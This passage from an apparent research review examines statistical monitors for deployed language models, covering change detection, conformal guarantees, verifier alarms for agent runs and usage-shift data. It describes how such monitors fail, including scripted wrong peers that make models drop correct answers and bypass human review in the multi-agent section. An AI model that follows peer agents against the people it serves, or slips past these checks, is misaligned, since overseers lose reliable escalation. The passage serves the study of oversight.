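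Recalibration worked because the new threshold came from the same mixture of prompts as the test. The pharmacy's threshold, set on September's mixture, works as long as the proportions of opening-hours and drug questions stay about the same. If more customers start using the assistant for homework, the false alarms return, even though no single kind of prompt has changed and the assistant may handle all of them well.

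The amount of reference data can also change which monitor looks better. In an earlier version of the paper, a betting monitor with 500 reference scores detected a gradual change in 30% of the traffic in all 30 streams, while the KS monitor with only 100 reference scores detected it in 13. With the same 500 scores, the KS monitor also detected the change in all 30 streams, and it took about 72 prompts compared with 123 for the betting monitor, so Leong withdrew the claim that the betting monitor was better.

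### Narrow and broad monitors

Leong's monitor uses only the classifier's score for each prompt, so it misses any change that doesn't affect those scores. Zhou and colleagues describe the general problem as a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth. A monitor built for one kind of change finds it quickly but may miss all others, while a broader monitor can find many kinds of change but takes longer to find each.

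A calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose software turns each of the pharmacy's questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Suppose the list has 384 numbers, a common length, and that in normal traffic they are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. A new topic then raises the average of one of them by half a standard deviation. With an average run length of 1,000 in place of 1/δ, the earlier delay approximation gives these delays:

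| What the monitor watches | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| The one number that changed | 55 questions |
| All 384 numbers, with the stake split evenly among them | 103 questions |
| Only the total distance from the normal average | 170,000 questions |
| One number that did not change | No limit |

Splitting the stake among several bets delays detection only slightly because wealth compounds, but it helps only if one of the bets fits the change. A new topic in real text usually shifts a combination of many numbers, and there are too many possible combinations to list. The distance monitor doesn't need a list, but when only one of the 384 numbers shifts, random variation in the other 383 hides the change.

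Zhou and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by having the bettor learn what to watch. After each case she guesses when a change might have begun, trains a classifier to tell the cases before that moment from those after it, and bets that the next case will look like the later ones. Her early bets are poor, but they improve if there is a difference to learn.

The experiments compared three versions of this bettor. The first reads embeddings, the second reads a short list of features that a small network extracts from them, and the third reads the answers to yes/no questions that a language model proposes, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. A combined monitor averages the embedding and question versions. The fixed monitors used for comparison either measured the distance from the centre of the calibration set or looked for a change that the researchers had described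 in words.

In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The question version detected this fastest, almost matching a monitor that was given the true difference between old and new reviews. A fixed monitor built from a text about atmosphere was slow, even though the topic was right. So an operator who correctly predicts a shift may still fail to write a good narrow monitor for it. In streams of bird photographs, the researchers raised the share of birds with yellow bills or with white crowns, and the combined monitor was fastest. The learning monitors clearly outperformed the fixed ones on white crowns. On yellow bills, a fixed monitor that was given the right feature did about as well as the versions without questions.

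Some of the advantage may come from how the monitors used their 30 calibration cases. The learning monitors compared each new case with all 30, while the fixed ones used half to define their score and half to start their p-values. Leong's withdrawn comparison shows that such a difference can matter, but Zhou and colleagues did not test its effect here.

### An update to a clinical scribe

The third dataset contains a real-world change to an AI scribe used at the University of California, San Francisco. The scribe drafts clinical notes, which clinicians then edit. On 25 February 2026 the vendor updated the scribe's model for rheumatology without disclosing the details. Zhou and colleagues collected 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after it, and recorded the clinicians' edits to each draft.

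All the learning monitors detected the update much sooner than the fixed ones. The embedding version and the combined monitor were fastest, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes and not just one feature. The question version was slower, but the hospital's AI operations team found it more useful because its questions showed that clinicians now had to delete unnecessary material less often.

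Many rheumatologists said that the update had improved the notes. The alarm was therefore evidence of a real change in the system, but not of harm. A hospital that stopped trusting its scribe at every such alarm would have done so here because of an improvement.

Like the other tests, this one met the method's assumptions by design. The run-length result requires that cases are independent, that those before the change all come from one distribution and, for detection, that those after it all come from another. The researchers drew notes at random from the earlier period and then from the later one, so the streams had no weekly pattern and no order among notes by the same clinician. In real traffic, one clinician's notes may resemble each other, and habits may change gradually after an update. If use was already drifting before the change, the 30 calibration cases do not represent any single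 period, and the bettor's wealth may grow because of the drift.

### What thirty calibration cases can support

Zhou and colleagues also simulated streams without a change to see how many calibration cases the method needs. With 30 or more, the average run length met its target in nearly every setting. With 10, it fell short when the target was 10,000. They used 30 in all their experiments.

This result is an average over calibration sets, and a single operator has only one. In the simpler simulation, the distribution of scores never changes, and the scores lie between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.22. The average of 30 such scores is too low by 0.04 or more about one time in six. The bettor then earns a little on almost every case although nothing has changed. By a rough calculation, her monitor typically gives a false alarm within several hundred cases, even with a target of 10,000.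 Other calibration sets have averages that are too high, and monitors that use them almost never give an alarm, which keeps the average over all calibration sets high.

This calculation doesn't carry over directly to the learning monitors, because they keep changing their scores and so don't repeat the same error forever. But it shows why 30 cases would not be enough for a run length of 365 million, which would limit a busy service to one false alarm a year.

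The question version is also expensive because a language model reads every case. A typical stream of 250 clinical notes cost $13.59, or about 5 cents per note. At that price, monitoring a million interactions a day would cost over $50,000 a day, so an operator would have to monitor a sample.

### Reweighting old cases to match new prompts

After an alarm, the operator needs a new threshold, but labelling new cases takes time. She can try to reuse the old labels by reweighting the old cases to match the new mix of inputs, as *WATCH* does. Each case's weight should be how common its input is now divided by how common it was before.

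This ratio is very hard to estimate for prompts. Almost no prompt appears twice, so counting doesn't work. The usual substitute is a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones, as in *WATCH*. But an embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and with only a few hundred prompts, the classifier can often find a combination of those numbers that separates the two groups perfectly. It then classifies every old prompt as completely unlike the new ones.

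Leong found this failure in three of the four safety classifiers. The software limited weights to between 0.1 and 10, and practically every old case received 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the correction did almost nothing, and the software gave no error message. A common check is the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted cases would carry as much information as the weighted ones. Here it was about 300 out of 300, which would normally be a perfect result.

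On the jailbreak prompts, coverage with Llama Guard dropped from 89% to 54%, and reweighting recovered only 2 points. When Leong compressed the embeddings to 32 numbers before reweighting, coverage rose to 88.5%, but with 128 numbers the weights collapsed again. The improvement at 32 numbers is less convincing than it looks, because all the calibration prompts were harmless and Leong labelled all the new ones harmful. With only two labels, a prediction set that contains both always includes the correct one but gives no information. Leong did not measure how often this happened, so the higher coverage may come from larger sets.

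Standard weighted conformal prediction adds an imaginary case with an infinitely bad score and gives it the weight of the new prompt. If the new prompt is unlike all the old ones, this weight outweighs everything else and the prediction set contains every possible answer. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the imaginary case the largest weight found among the old cases, and uses one threshold for a whole batch of new prompts.

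Their bounds imply that, with a target of 90%, the sets contain every answer if the effective sample size is below 9 and never have to if it is 81 or more. In between, whether they contain every answer depends on how the weights are spread.

The change has a drawback that follows from the formula. With the setting Lin and colleagues recommend, multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged, so the method does not become more cautious when all the weights are low, contrary to what they write. If a classifier separated old and new prompts so well that all the old ones got the same tiny weight, the method would return the uncorrected threshold. The standard version would return a useless set, which would at least alert users to the problem.

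### Coverage across exam subjects

Lin and colleagues tested their method on six-option exam questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with each of 16 open models. The target was 90%.

Without reweighting, every model had pairs of subjects with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs were below 90%. Reweighting raised the median coverage for all 16 models and reduced the number of pairs with poor coverage, but it made the sets somewhat larger and left some pairs below 90%.

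The gains were largest where the uncorrected method had failed worst. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method corrects for the shift and doesn't simply enlarge every set. But when two subjects are far apart, the weights are usually uneven, which lowers the effective sample size and automatically makes the sets larger. This alone would help distant subjects most, even if the weights were poor estimates. A comparison with unweighted sets enlarged to the same size could separate the two explanations, but the main comparison was with the uncorrected method.

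The operator can't settle this with the theorem either. It guarantees coverage of 90% minus a term that measures how differently the model's scores behave in the old and new subjects. She would need correct answers from the new subject to estimate that term, and if she had enough of them, she could recalibrate.

The method also needs a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new subject before it can compute any weights, so it can't protect the first users who bring a new kind of question. These tests were easy to score because each question had six options and one right answer. Lin and colleagues note that free text would require new scores and new ways of evaluating them.

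### Releasing only answers that meet a certified cutoff

A method can give a stronger guarantee about failures if it receives a verdict on every output. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hospital that runs its own question-answering model and keeps training it on local data. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail a rule-based check of doses, contraindications and citations. This check, which the paper calls a verifier, passes or fails each answer and always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

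The model answers each question five times, and the agreement among its answers gives a confidence score. Each of 15 confidence cutoffs has its own bettor, who gains when an answer that meets her cutoff passes the check and loses when one fails. This is the reversed bet described earlier, which collects evidence that the failure rate is low. Once her wealth reaches a set level, the system certifies her cutoff. It releases the answers that meet the least strict certified cutoff, or nothing if no cutoff is certified.

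Suppose the hospital tests 15 cutoffs against a 5% failure target and accepts a 5% chance of certifying a bad one. A bettor then has to reach a wealth of about 490 for certification. Even at the largest stake the method allows, each pass multiplies her wealth by only 1.026, so she needs about 240 passes in a row, and a single failure halves her wealth.

The bettors also have to learn from withheld answers, since otherwise a system that starts by releasing nothing would never certify anything. The verifier therefore has to check every answer, although Khosravi and Huo also describe a variant that checks only some. The method is useful only when the verdict arrives after the answer has gone out, because otherwise the hospital can withhold the answers that fail and needs no statistics.

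To test their method under shift, Khosravi and Huo sorted medical exam questions and school maths problems by the model's confidence and rearranged them in 16 ways designed to be difficult. They ran each arrangement 10 times, and their method's failure rate among released answers never exceeded the target. Conformal risk control, a standard method that sets its threshold once from a calibration sample, exceeded the target in 36 of the 160 runs, and its worst final failure rate was 14.6%.

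However, the new method released no answers in 9 of the 16 arrangements, and a system that never answers can't exceed a failure target. The paper's abstract is therefore wrong to claim that the method met its target and released answers in every setting. The other seven arrangements are better evidence, because the method released some answers in them and still stayed within the target. Conformal risk control also released no answers in nine arrangements.

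The targets in the main tests were also looser than the hospital's. For each of eight benchmarks, the researchers chose the lowest target on their list at which at least one standard method released any answers. The model failed 31.5% of the time on one set of medical exam questions. With a target of 20%, the method released 39% of the model's answers, and 11% of those were wrong. Only the maths problems, which the model failed 5% of the time, had a target of 5%.

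In another experiment, the researchers retrained the models between rounds on answers that had passed the check. Over 100 runs, the method never exceeded its targets, which ranged from 15% to 40%, and it released at least half of the answers. This supports the claim that the method can handle a model that keeps changing.

The proof is more limited than these results suggest. A certificate is based on past answers, so a cutoff that was safe can become unsafe after a shift. The bound on the failure rate therefore includes an extra term for drift, and the operator needs to know how large the drift can be. The proof also assumes that higher-confidence answers fail no more often than lower-confidence ones. A new kind of question on which the model is confidently wrong would violate this assumption.

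### The tested shifts and open-ended use

The four studies cover very different changes, and they also differ in what the method learned about the new cases.

| Study | What changed | Information about the new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Leong | Harmless prompts gave way to mostly harmful ones | The classifier's scores; embeddings for the reweighting |
| Zhou and colleagues | The share of cases with one feature, or the scribe's model | The text or image itself |
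| Lin and colleagues | The exam subject | A batch of prompts without answers |
| Khosravi and Huo | The order of benchmark questions, or the model's training | A pass or fail for every answer |

Apart from the scribe update, the researchers chose every change, and the data for it existed before the test began. Most changes came at one known step, after the monitor had processed a few dozen to a few hundred cases from a fixed pool. An open-ended service may never have such a stable period before a change. New uses start small, overlap and grow at different rates. If homework questions begin as 1% of the pharmacy's traffic, their share is below the smallest Leong tested (4%) and far below the 20% that the KS monitor needed.

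The exam subjects come closest to a variety of tasks, but every task had the same format and a single right answer. When a pharmacy customer asks for help with a difficult letter, there may be no list of possible answers to cover and no pass-or-fail check. Conformal selective acting, the method with the firmest results on failures, requires such a check.

In all of these experiments, the prompts also did not depend on what the system did. In the last study, retraining changed the models, but their answers did not affect the exam questions. The experiments did not include customers rewording rejected questions or users returning because a risky answer had worked.

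## Experiments on agents and groups of models

When several models work on a task together, each one reads what the others have written, so part of its input comes from the system. Hu and Su tested how this affects a calibrated guarantee in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026). They calibrated models on questions the models had answered alone, then measured coverage when the same models could also see answers attributed to other models.

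### Coverage when the peers are wrong

Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters first answered four-option multiple-choice questions on their own. Hu and Su used these answers to compute a threshold for 90% coverage, and the prediction set contained every option to which a model gave enough probability to meet it. The models then saw each question again with six one-line messages from invented peers. A typical message said that a peer named Mary thought the answer was B.

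When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the peers disagreed or all gave the correct answer, it rose to about 94%. Giving one peer a title such as lab supervisor made little difference. In Hu and Su's illustration, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 42%. When the model answers alone, it assigns a probability of 55% to the correct option, so the set contains that option. After reading the peers' answers, the model assigns 25% to the correct option and 70% to a wrong one, so the set contains only the wrong option.

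Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities and calibrated the result as one system. Its coverage fell from 90% to 76%, but the loss was very uneven across questions. The table sorts the questions by the probability the system assigned to the correct answer when no peers were present.

| Probability of the correct answer without peers | Coverage without peers | Coverage with unanimous wrong peers |
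|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth of questions | 13% | 24% |
| Next tenth | 87% | 47% |
| Next fifth | 100% | 71% |
| Next three tenths | 100% | 84% |
| Highest three tenths | 100% | 97% |

The second row contains the lowest-confidence questions that the sets still mostly covered. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee coverage for every subgroup, but that limit doesn't explain this loss, because coverage in the group was close to the target until the peers appeared. The 47% figure is imprecise because the group has only about 30 of the test's roughly 300 questions, and its coverage varied by about 20 points between random splits of the data.

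Qwen and Gemma were about equally confident when they answered alone, but wrong peers lowered Qwen's average probability for the correct answer by 75 percentage points and Gemma's by 15. A larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was the most confident without peers, but its coverage fell to 63%. In a broader test of six models on seven kinds of task, coverage fell to 70%.

### Which monitors would react

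A monitor that reads only the questions can't detect any of this, because the questions are the same in both conditions. The correct answers are also the same, and only the probabilities that the models assign to the answers have changed.

If every question came with wrong peers, the share of misses would rise from 10% to about 24%. By the earlier delay approximation, a monitor with labels and a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm would detect this after about 54 labelled questions. If only a tenth of the questions came with wrong peers, the overall share of misses would rise to just 11.4%, and the same monitor would need about 4,400 labels. Hu and Su call an average coverage of 76% reassuring, which is hard to accept when the target is 90%. The danger they describe is more realistic in the second case, where average coverage barely changes.

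Monitoring the scores without labels might also work. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that drift can begin in a model's prompts, its tools, its retrieval system or the feedback it receives, and suggests running change detection on the conformal scores. Hu and Su did not test a monitor, but the share of the averaged system's prediction sets that contained a single answer fell from 44.6% without peers to 9.2% with unanimous wrong peers. A monitor given both rates would need about 15 questions to detect the change.

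This may not work for every system. The averaged system became less certain partly because its four models reacted differently to the peers. A single model that adopts the wrong answer with full confidence could produce scores that look normal. An alarm also wouldn't show whether the peers were wrong, because correct peers change the scores too. If the models normally exchange messages, the reference data must include conversations, as in Helm and colleagues' control charts.

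### Repairs that failed and one that worked

Reweighting the old cases, as *WATCH* does, has no effect because each question is as common as before, so every weight is 1. An operator could instead treat the peers' messages as part of the input and estimate how common each conversation is. Hu and Su object that whoever controls the messages can change them after seeing the operator's estimate, so there is no fixed distribution to estimate.

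Separate thresholds for each model did not solve the problem either. Llama had seemed unaffected under one shared threshold, with 99% coverage, because the other three models gave many correct answers almost no probability, which made the threshold very loose. With separate thresholds, coverage was 72% for Llama, 74% for Mistral and 61% for Qwen, and only Gemma stayed at 90%. Separate thresholds worked better with a 95% target, raising coverage to about 90% for Qwen and about 88% for Mistral.

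Calibrating on answers the models had given under the same pressure from wrong peers did restore overall coverage to 90%, and it raised coverage in the vulnerable group from 47% to 84%. The minimum probability for including an answer fell from about 10% to 1%, and the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options.

Hu and Su argue that an operator usually can't use this repair because she doesn't know in advance which questions will come with wrong peers. Applying the looser threshold to every question would raise coverage on ordinary ones above 90%, but it would also make the sets larger for all questions, and the guarantee would hold only for peers that behave like those in her calibration set.

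Some systems use the size of the prediction set to decide when to act without a person. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) let three models discuss a question over four rounds and averaged the probabilities the models stated. If the prediction set contains one answer, the system acts on it, and if it contains several, a person decides. The researchers calibrated a separate threshold for each round on the discussions themselves, and coverage stayed close to the target.

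On 4,158 exam questions, the models ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer 586 times. The prediction set contained more than one answer in 82% of these cases, so the system would have sent them to a person. It would also have sent 32% of the cases in which the models agreed on the correct answer. Simple cutoffs on the models' average confidence did about as well, flagging 79% to 80% of the wrong agreements. The coverage guarantee holds for a round chosen in advance, but not if the operator saves time by having the system stop the discussion as soon as a set contains one answer.

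Hu and Su rebuilt this decision rule with their own four models but calibrated it on answers the models gave alone. When peers' wrong answers changed the system's preferred answer from correct to wrong, the system would have acted on the wrong answer without asking a person in 12% of cases. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model alone, the share was 71%. Calibrating on answers given under peer pressure reduced the 12% to 2.6%, but the system then acted without a person on only 3.6% of all questions. Hu and Su compare this with 44.6% without peers and conclude that recalibration removes nearly all of the system's autonomy. However, most of that loss came before recalibration, since the old threshold already allowed the system to act on only 9.2% of questions when the peers were wrong.

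This result shows what happens when the discussions in deployment differ from those in calibration, a difference that a compromised or malfunctioning agent could cause. It doesn't show that the original design fails, because Wang and colleagues calibrated on real discussions between their models.

### Turning a verifier's scores into an alarm

For a single agent, the natural unit is a whole run, the sequence of steps it takes to complete one task. Many developers add a verifier, a second model that scores the run after each step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) converts these scores into an alarm with a limit on false alarms.

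The null hypothesis is that the scores come from a run that will end with a correct result. The alternative is that they come from a run that will fail. After each step, E-valuator estimates how much more common the scores so far are among failing runs than among successful ones. Suppose 60% of past runs succeeded, and a classifier trained on their scores gives the current run a 20% chance of success. The odds of failure are then 4 to 1. Among all past runs they were only 0.4 to 0.6, so the ratio is

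M = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 6

If the ratio were exact, M would not be expected to grow at any step of a successful run. By Ville's inequality, an alarm at M = 10 would then stop at most 10% of successful runs, however many steps they took. But the classifier only estimates the ratio, so this guarantee can fail.

Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the alarm level from data. They hold back part of the calibration set and record the highest value of M reached by each successful run in that part. The alarm level is one of the largest of these values, chosen so that the false-alarm rate stays below its limit unless the held-back runs are unrepresentative by chance. For an overall limit of 10%, they allow a false-alarm rate of 9% and a 1% chance of unrepresentative runs, which requires at least 49 successful runs in the held-back part. A limit of 1%, split in the same proportions, requires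 765. With fewer runs, the alarm level is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

The experiments tested the method on six sets of maths problems and factual questions, using two agents that call tools and one model that reasons step by step. The verifiers were weak, scoring a successful run higher than a failing one only 59% to 70% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The following results are from a set of questions that require combining several facts, with the false-alarm limit at 40%.

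| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score with no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a form of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator stayed within its limit in all six sets and caught at least as many failing runs as any other method that did so. But a limit of 40% is very loose, and few operators would accept an alarm that stops almost a third of successful runs. On one set of maths problems, stopping runs early with E-valuator cut computation to 84% of the original but also lowered the share of correct answers from 57% to 49%.

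Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) obtained a different result with a simpler rule. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, they raise an alarm as soon as the verifier's score falls below one calibrated threshold. On maths problems, this rule caught about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator and caught them earlier, after about half of the steps. One of the two E-valuator versions they tested exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%. The other, which sets its level from held-back runs as described above, stayed within them.

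The simple rule is nearly the same as the calibrated threshold that did badly in Sadhuka and colleagues' tests. The verifier is a likely reason for the different results. Schirmer and colleagues used one that identified more than 90% of a small model's wrong solutions at a false-alarm limit of about 30%, and a plain threshold loses little when the scores are that good. When they replaced the verifier with the small model's own word probabilities, the share of wrong solutions identified fell to about half. Their measure of delay includes only the runs that a method caught, so a method that catches difficult cases late looks slower than one that misses them.

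Both groups drew calibration and test runs from the same sources, as their guarantees require, so neither tested a shift. If the pharmacy's refill agent started to work with a supplier whose website often times out, its successful runs would contain failed attempts and repeated steps. The verifier would give these runs lower scores, and the monitor would stop more of them than the false-alarm limit allows. A more dangerous shift would produce failing runs that look like successful ones. The limit doesn't cover this case because it applies only to successful runs.

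### Confidence over long runs

An agent can also estimate its own chance of success. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) asked agents for this estimate after every step and compared it with the final outcome. They propose three rules for such tests. The statistical analysis must resample whole runs, because estimates from the same run share one outcome. Results from early and late steps should be reported separately. Every method should be compared with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far, not the run's total length.

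In the first test, a model with 32 billion parameters answered 300 questions by searching for facts in at most six steps each. Its average error was about 13 percentage points, but it was too pessimistic by 17 points at the first step and too optimistic by 32 points at the sixth. Recalibrating on all steps together reduced the average error to 3 points but left the errors at late steps almost unchanged. The average hid errors at individual steps, just as it can hide errors in individual groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model from Google, answered more of the same questions correctly but was too optimistic at every step, with an average error of 25 points.

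The longer test used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent must find and move objects, with up to 50 steps per task. The table shows results for four ways of estimating the chance of success, using two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The calibration error is the average gap between the estimated and actual success rates. The ranking score is the probability that a moment in a successful run gets a higher estimate than a moment in a failing one.

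| Estimate | Calibration error, in points (Qwen / Llama) | Ranking score (Qwen / Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated chance of success | 21 / 65 | 0.53 / 0.29 |
| The same, recalibrated | 1 / less than 0.1 | 0.55 / 0.50 |
| Product of the agent's confidence in each step | 19 / 9 | 0.73 / 0.66 |
| Number of steps taken | 2 / 1 | 0.76 / 0.77 |

Counting steps worked best because successful runs end early. Qwen took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time on the easiest type of task, compared with 46 steps and 14% on the hardest. Most runs still going near step 50 are therefore about to fail, but the agents didn't lower their estimates of success enough. In the last ten steps, Qwen's estimates were too high by 42 points and Llama's by 83.

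Llama's ranking score of 0.29 is worse than chance, so an operator who trusted its estimates would have done better to ignore them. Recalibration made the estimates almost perfectly calibrated by replacing them with nearly the same number at every step, which is right on average but can't be used to distinguish good runs from bad ones.

No method did best in every test. With Gemini on the short questions, the number of steps was almost useless for ranking runs, and the agent's stated confidence ranked them better. The step count would also fail after a shift to longer tasks, because successful runs would then take more steps. Lin and colleagues did not test trained methods that read the whole run, so their results don't show whether those would do better.

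They also measured how errors at different steps relate, using a planning program that finds the shortest way to finish each task. A step counted as correct if it didn't increase the remaining distance to the goal. If Qwen's steps had been independent, 49% of its runs would have had 20 correct steps in a row, but 62% did. Errors therefore cluster in some runs, and an operator can't compute the reliability of a run from the average reliability of its steps. If she assumes nothing about how errors relate, she can only bound a run's failure rate by adding up the error rates of its steps. For 50 steps with a 2% error rate each, that bound is 100%, so she has to calibrate on whole runs to get a useful guarantee about them.

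An alarm would also have to come early, because a monitor that waits for several bad steps uses up time the agent needs to recover. In runs that contained an error, the first error came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and the stated confidence in the action at that step was about 85% for both agents. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's ended in success.

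### Scripted peers, short tasks and missing outcomes

The six peers in the conformity study were lines of text that agreed with each other by design, gave no reasons and didn't respond to the model. Real agents might persuade each other more effectively, or they might notice the mistake. Hu and Su did not vary the number of wrong peers or test a working multi-agent system, and leave both to future work. Wang and colleagues studied real discussions, but each one concerned a single exam question. The groups didn't remember earlier cases, so a mistaken belief couldn't spread from one task to the next.

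All of these tasks also had an answer key or a simulator that determined success, and most were short. The question-answering agent took about three steps on average, and the longest runs had 50. An agent that works on a software project for days may take thousands of steps, and it may not be clear until much later whether it succeeded. Collecting calibration data from such an agent is also slow. If it completes one task successfully each day, it takes more than two years to produce the 765 successful runs that E-valuator needs for a 1% false-alarm limit, and the tasks should not change during that time.

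The researchers could check for false alarms in these experiments because they knew how every run would have ended. An operator who stops a run after an alarm never learns whether it would have succeeded. The runs that finish are a selected sample, so recalibrating on them alone would give the wrong threshold. The operator can get unbiased data by letting a random share of flagged runs continue, but some of those may be the harmful runs the monitor was meant to stop.

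## Records from deployed systems

In the experiments, the researchers decided which data counted as normal, but the operator of a deployed assistant has to find a normal period in the assistant's traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic publish studies of what people ask their assistants, which give a rough idea of how long the mix of requests stays the same.

### How fast the mix of requests moves

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations held on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted one message from each conversation by topic. The last row of the table is the remainder.

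| Topic | July 2024 | About a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, such as programming | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |
| Everything else | 7% | 11% |

About 19% of the messages would have to change topic for the first column to match the second. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to paid work also rose from 53% to 73%, and the number of messages per day grew almost sixfold.

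Suppose an operator had used the first column as a fixed baseline, with the earlier average run length of 365 million messages. By the earlier delay approximation, a monitor designed for exactly this change would need about 160 messages to detect the difference between the two columns. If the shares had changed at a constant rate, detecting the change that had built up after one month would take about 20,000 messages, or half an hour of traffic at a million messages a day. A real monitor would be slower because nobody knows the second column in advance, but it would still have raised an alarm long before the end of the year.

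The harm from such a shift could be small. If the assistant's replies are wrong for 4% of writing requests, 25% of requests for information and 10% of everything else, the new mix of requests raises the overall error rate from 9.9% to 12.2%. An operator who stopped trusting her guarantee at the first alarm would have given it up within weeks, when the error rate had risen by only a fraction of a percentage point.

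Following the same customers over time would not have avoided the shift. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the falling share of work messages mainly to changes within each group of existing users, and less to new users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), an independent study of donated conversations, has similar findings.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* reports that participants brought a steadily wider range of topics to the assistant, including more questions about health and mental health, and that the variety rose markedly after OpenAI released GPT-4o.

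The mix of uses at Anthropic also changed quickly. The March edition of its Economic Index, a series of studies on the use of its model Claude, compares samples from November 2025 and February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Over those three months, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations in the chat product, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of this to students' winter holidays and part to an influx of more casual users. Some changes reverse, as with management tasks, which fell from 5% to 3% of Claude's use between January and August 2025, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, and were back at 5% in the chat product by February 2026.

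Almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one. This favors methods that reweight old cases, which need old examples of whatever people ask now. But the index assigns each conversation to a task from O\*NET, a US government catalogue of what workers do, so a new kind of request would probably end up under the nearest existing entry.

### Weekends, tax day and new features

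For the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) replaced one-week samples with continuous sampling. The share of personal conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, but had dropped sharply by April 16.

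Calibrating on whole weeks accounts for weekends, but the reference period must cover a year to include one tax season, and over one year about a fifth of ChatGPT's traffic moved between topics. A reference period long enough to cover seasonal changes therefore mixes old habits with new ones. The earlier proofs do not establish whether a stable pattern of use exists, and one is hard to find in the published figures for these two products.

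Some shifts follow a release with a known date. Media requests to ChatGPT spiked in April 2025 after OpenAI added new image generation, then settled well above their old level. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gives their share as 7.8% after another image release in April 2026. Operators can plan to recalibrate after their own releases, but they can't plan this way for changes that users make on their own. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the growth in messages per user both to better models and to people slowly discovering new uses for old capabilities.

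### Counting cases when the user is an agent's supervisor

These studies provide less information about agents. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers July 2024 to September 2026, excludes company accounts and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI notes that the data therefore probably underrepresent business and technical uses.

Anthropic's index includes Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but the agent splits a piece of work into many small calls to the model, and the index labels each call as a separate task. If engineers changed how the agent divides its work, the measured mix of tasks would change even if users wanted the same things. A monitor calibrated on single calls would raise an alarm for the same reason, so whole sessions are the safer unit to calibrate on.

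Whole agent sessions contain fewer human reactions than chats, though. Anthropic found that the median chat conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds, whereas the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. In a chat, a customer rewording her question three times is a sign that the first answers were poor. An agent's user may see only the final result, and an operator who hoped to use customers' reactions as cheap labels gets fewer per task.

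Use of Anthropic's programming interface, through which other companies build on Claude, is also changing. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the share of use for sales outreach at least doubled, as did the share for automated trading and market monitoring. In both, the software can influence its later inputs, since an email can prompt a reply and a trade can move a price. Anthropic's figures don't measure how strong that feedback is.

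### Changes behind an unchanged model name

The system can change as well as its use. The pharmacy chain probably rents its model from a provider, which can alter the model, its instructions or the machines it runs on without renaming it. Any of these changes can shift the scores to which the pharmacy applies its threshold.

In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024) collected responses from 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) and compared them with responses from the Llama models that Meta had published. The responses at 11 endpoints followed a different distribution. This was a single comparison with a known original, so it doesn't show how often an endpoint changes after an operator starts to rely on it.

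Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured that. For more than four months they sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from 10 providers and recorded the probabilities of the likeliest first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, even if nobody has touched the model. So the test compares averages:

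1. Take the latest 24 hourly samples and the 24 before them.
2. For each token, compute the average logarithm of its probability in each group, then average the absolute differences over all tokens.
3. Raise an alarm if the result is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average.

The test fired 37 times, at 29 endpoints from 7 providers. The overall rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If that rate were constant, a pharmacy that calibrated on a typical endpoint and relied on it for three months would have about a 19% chance of at least one suspected change. The test found no change at OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of tracking, while Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

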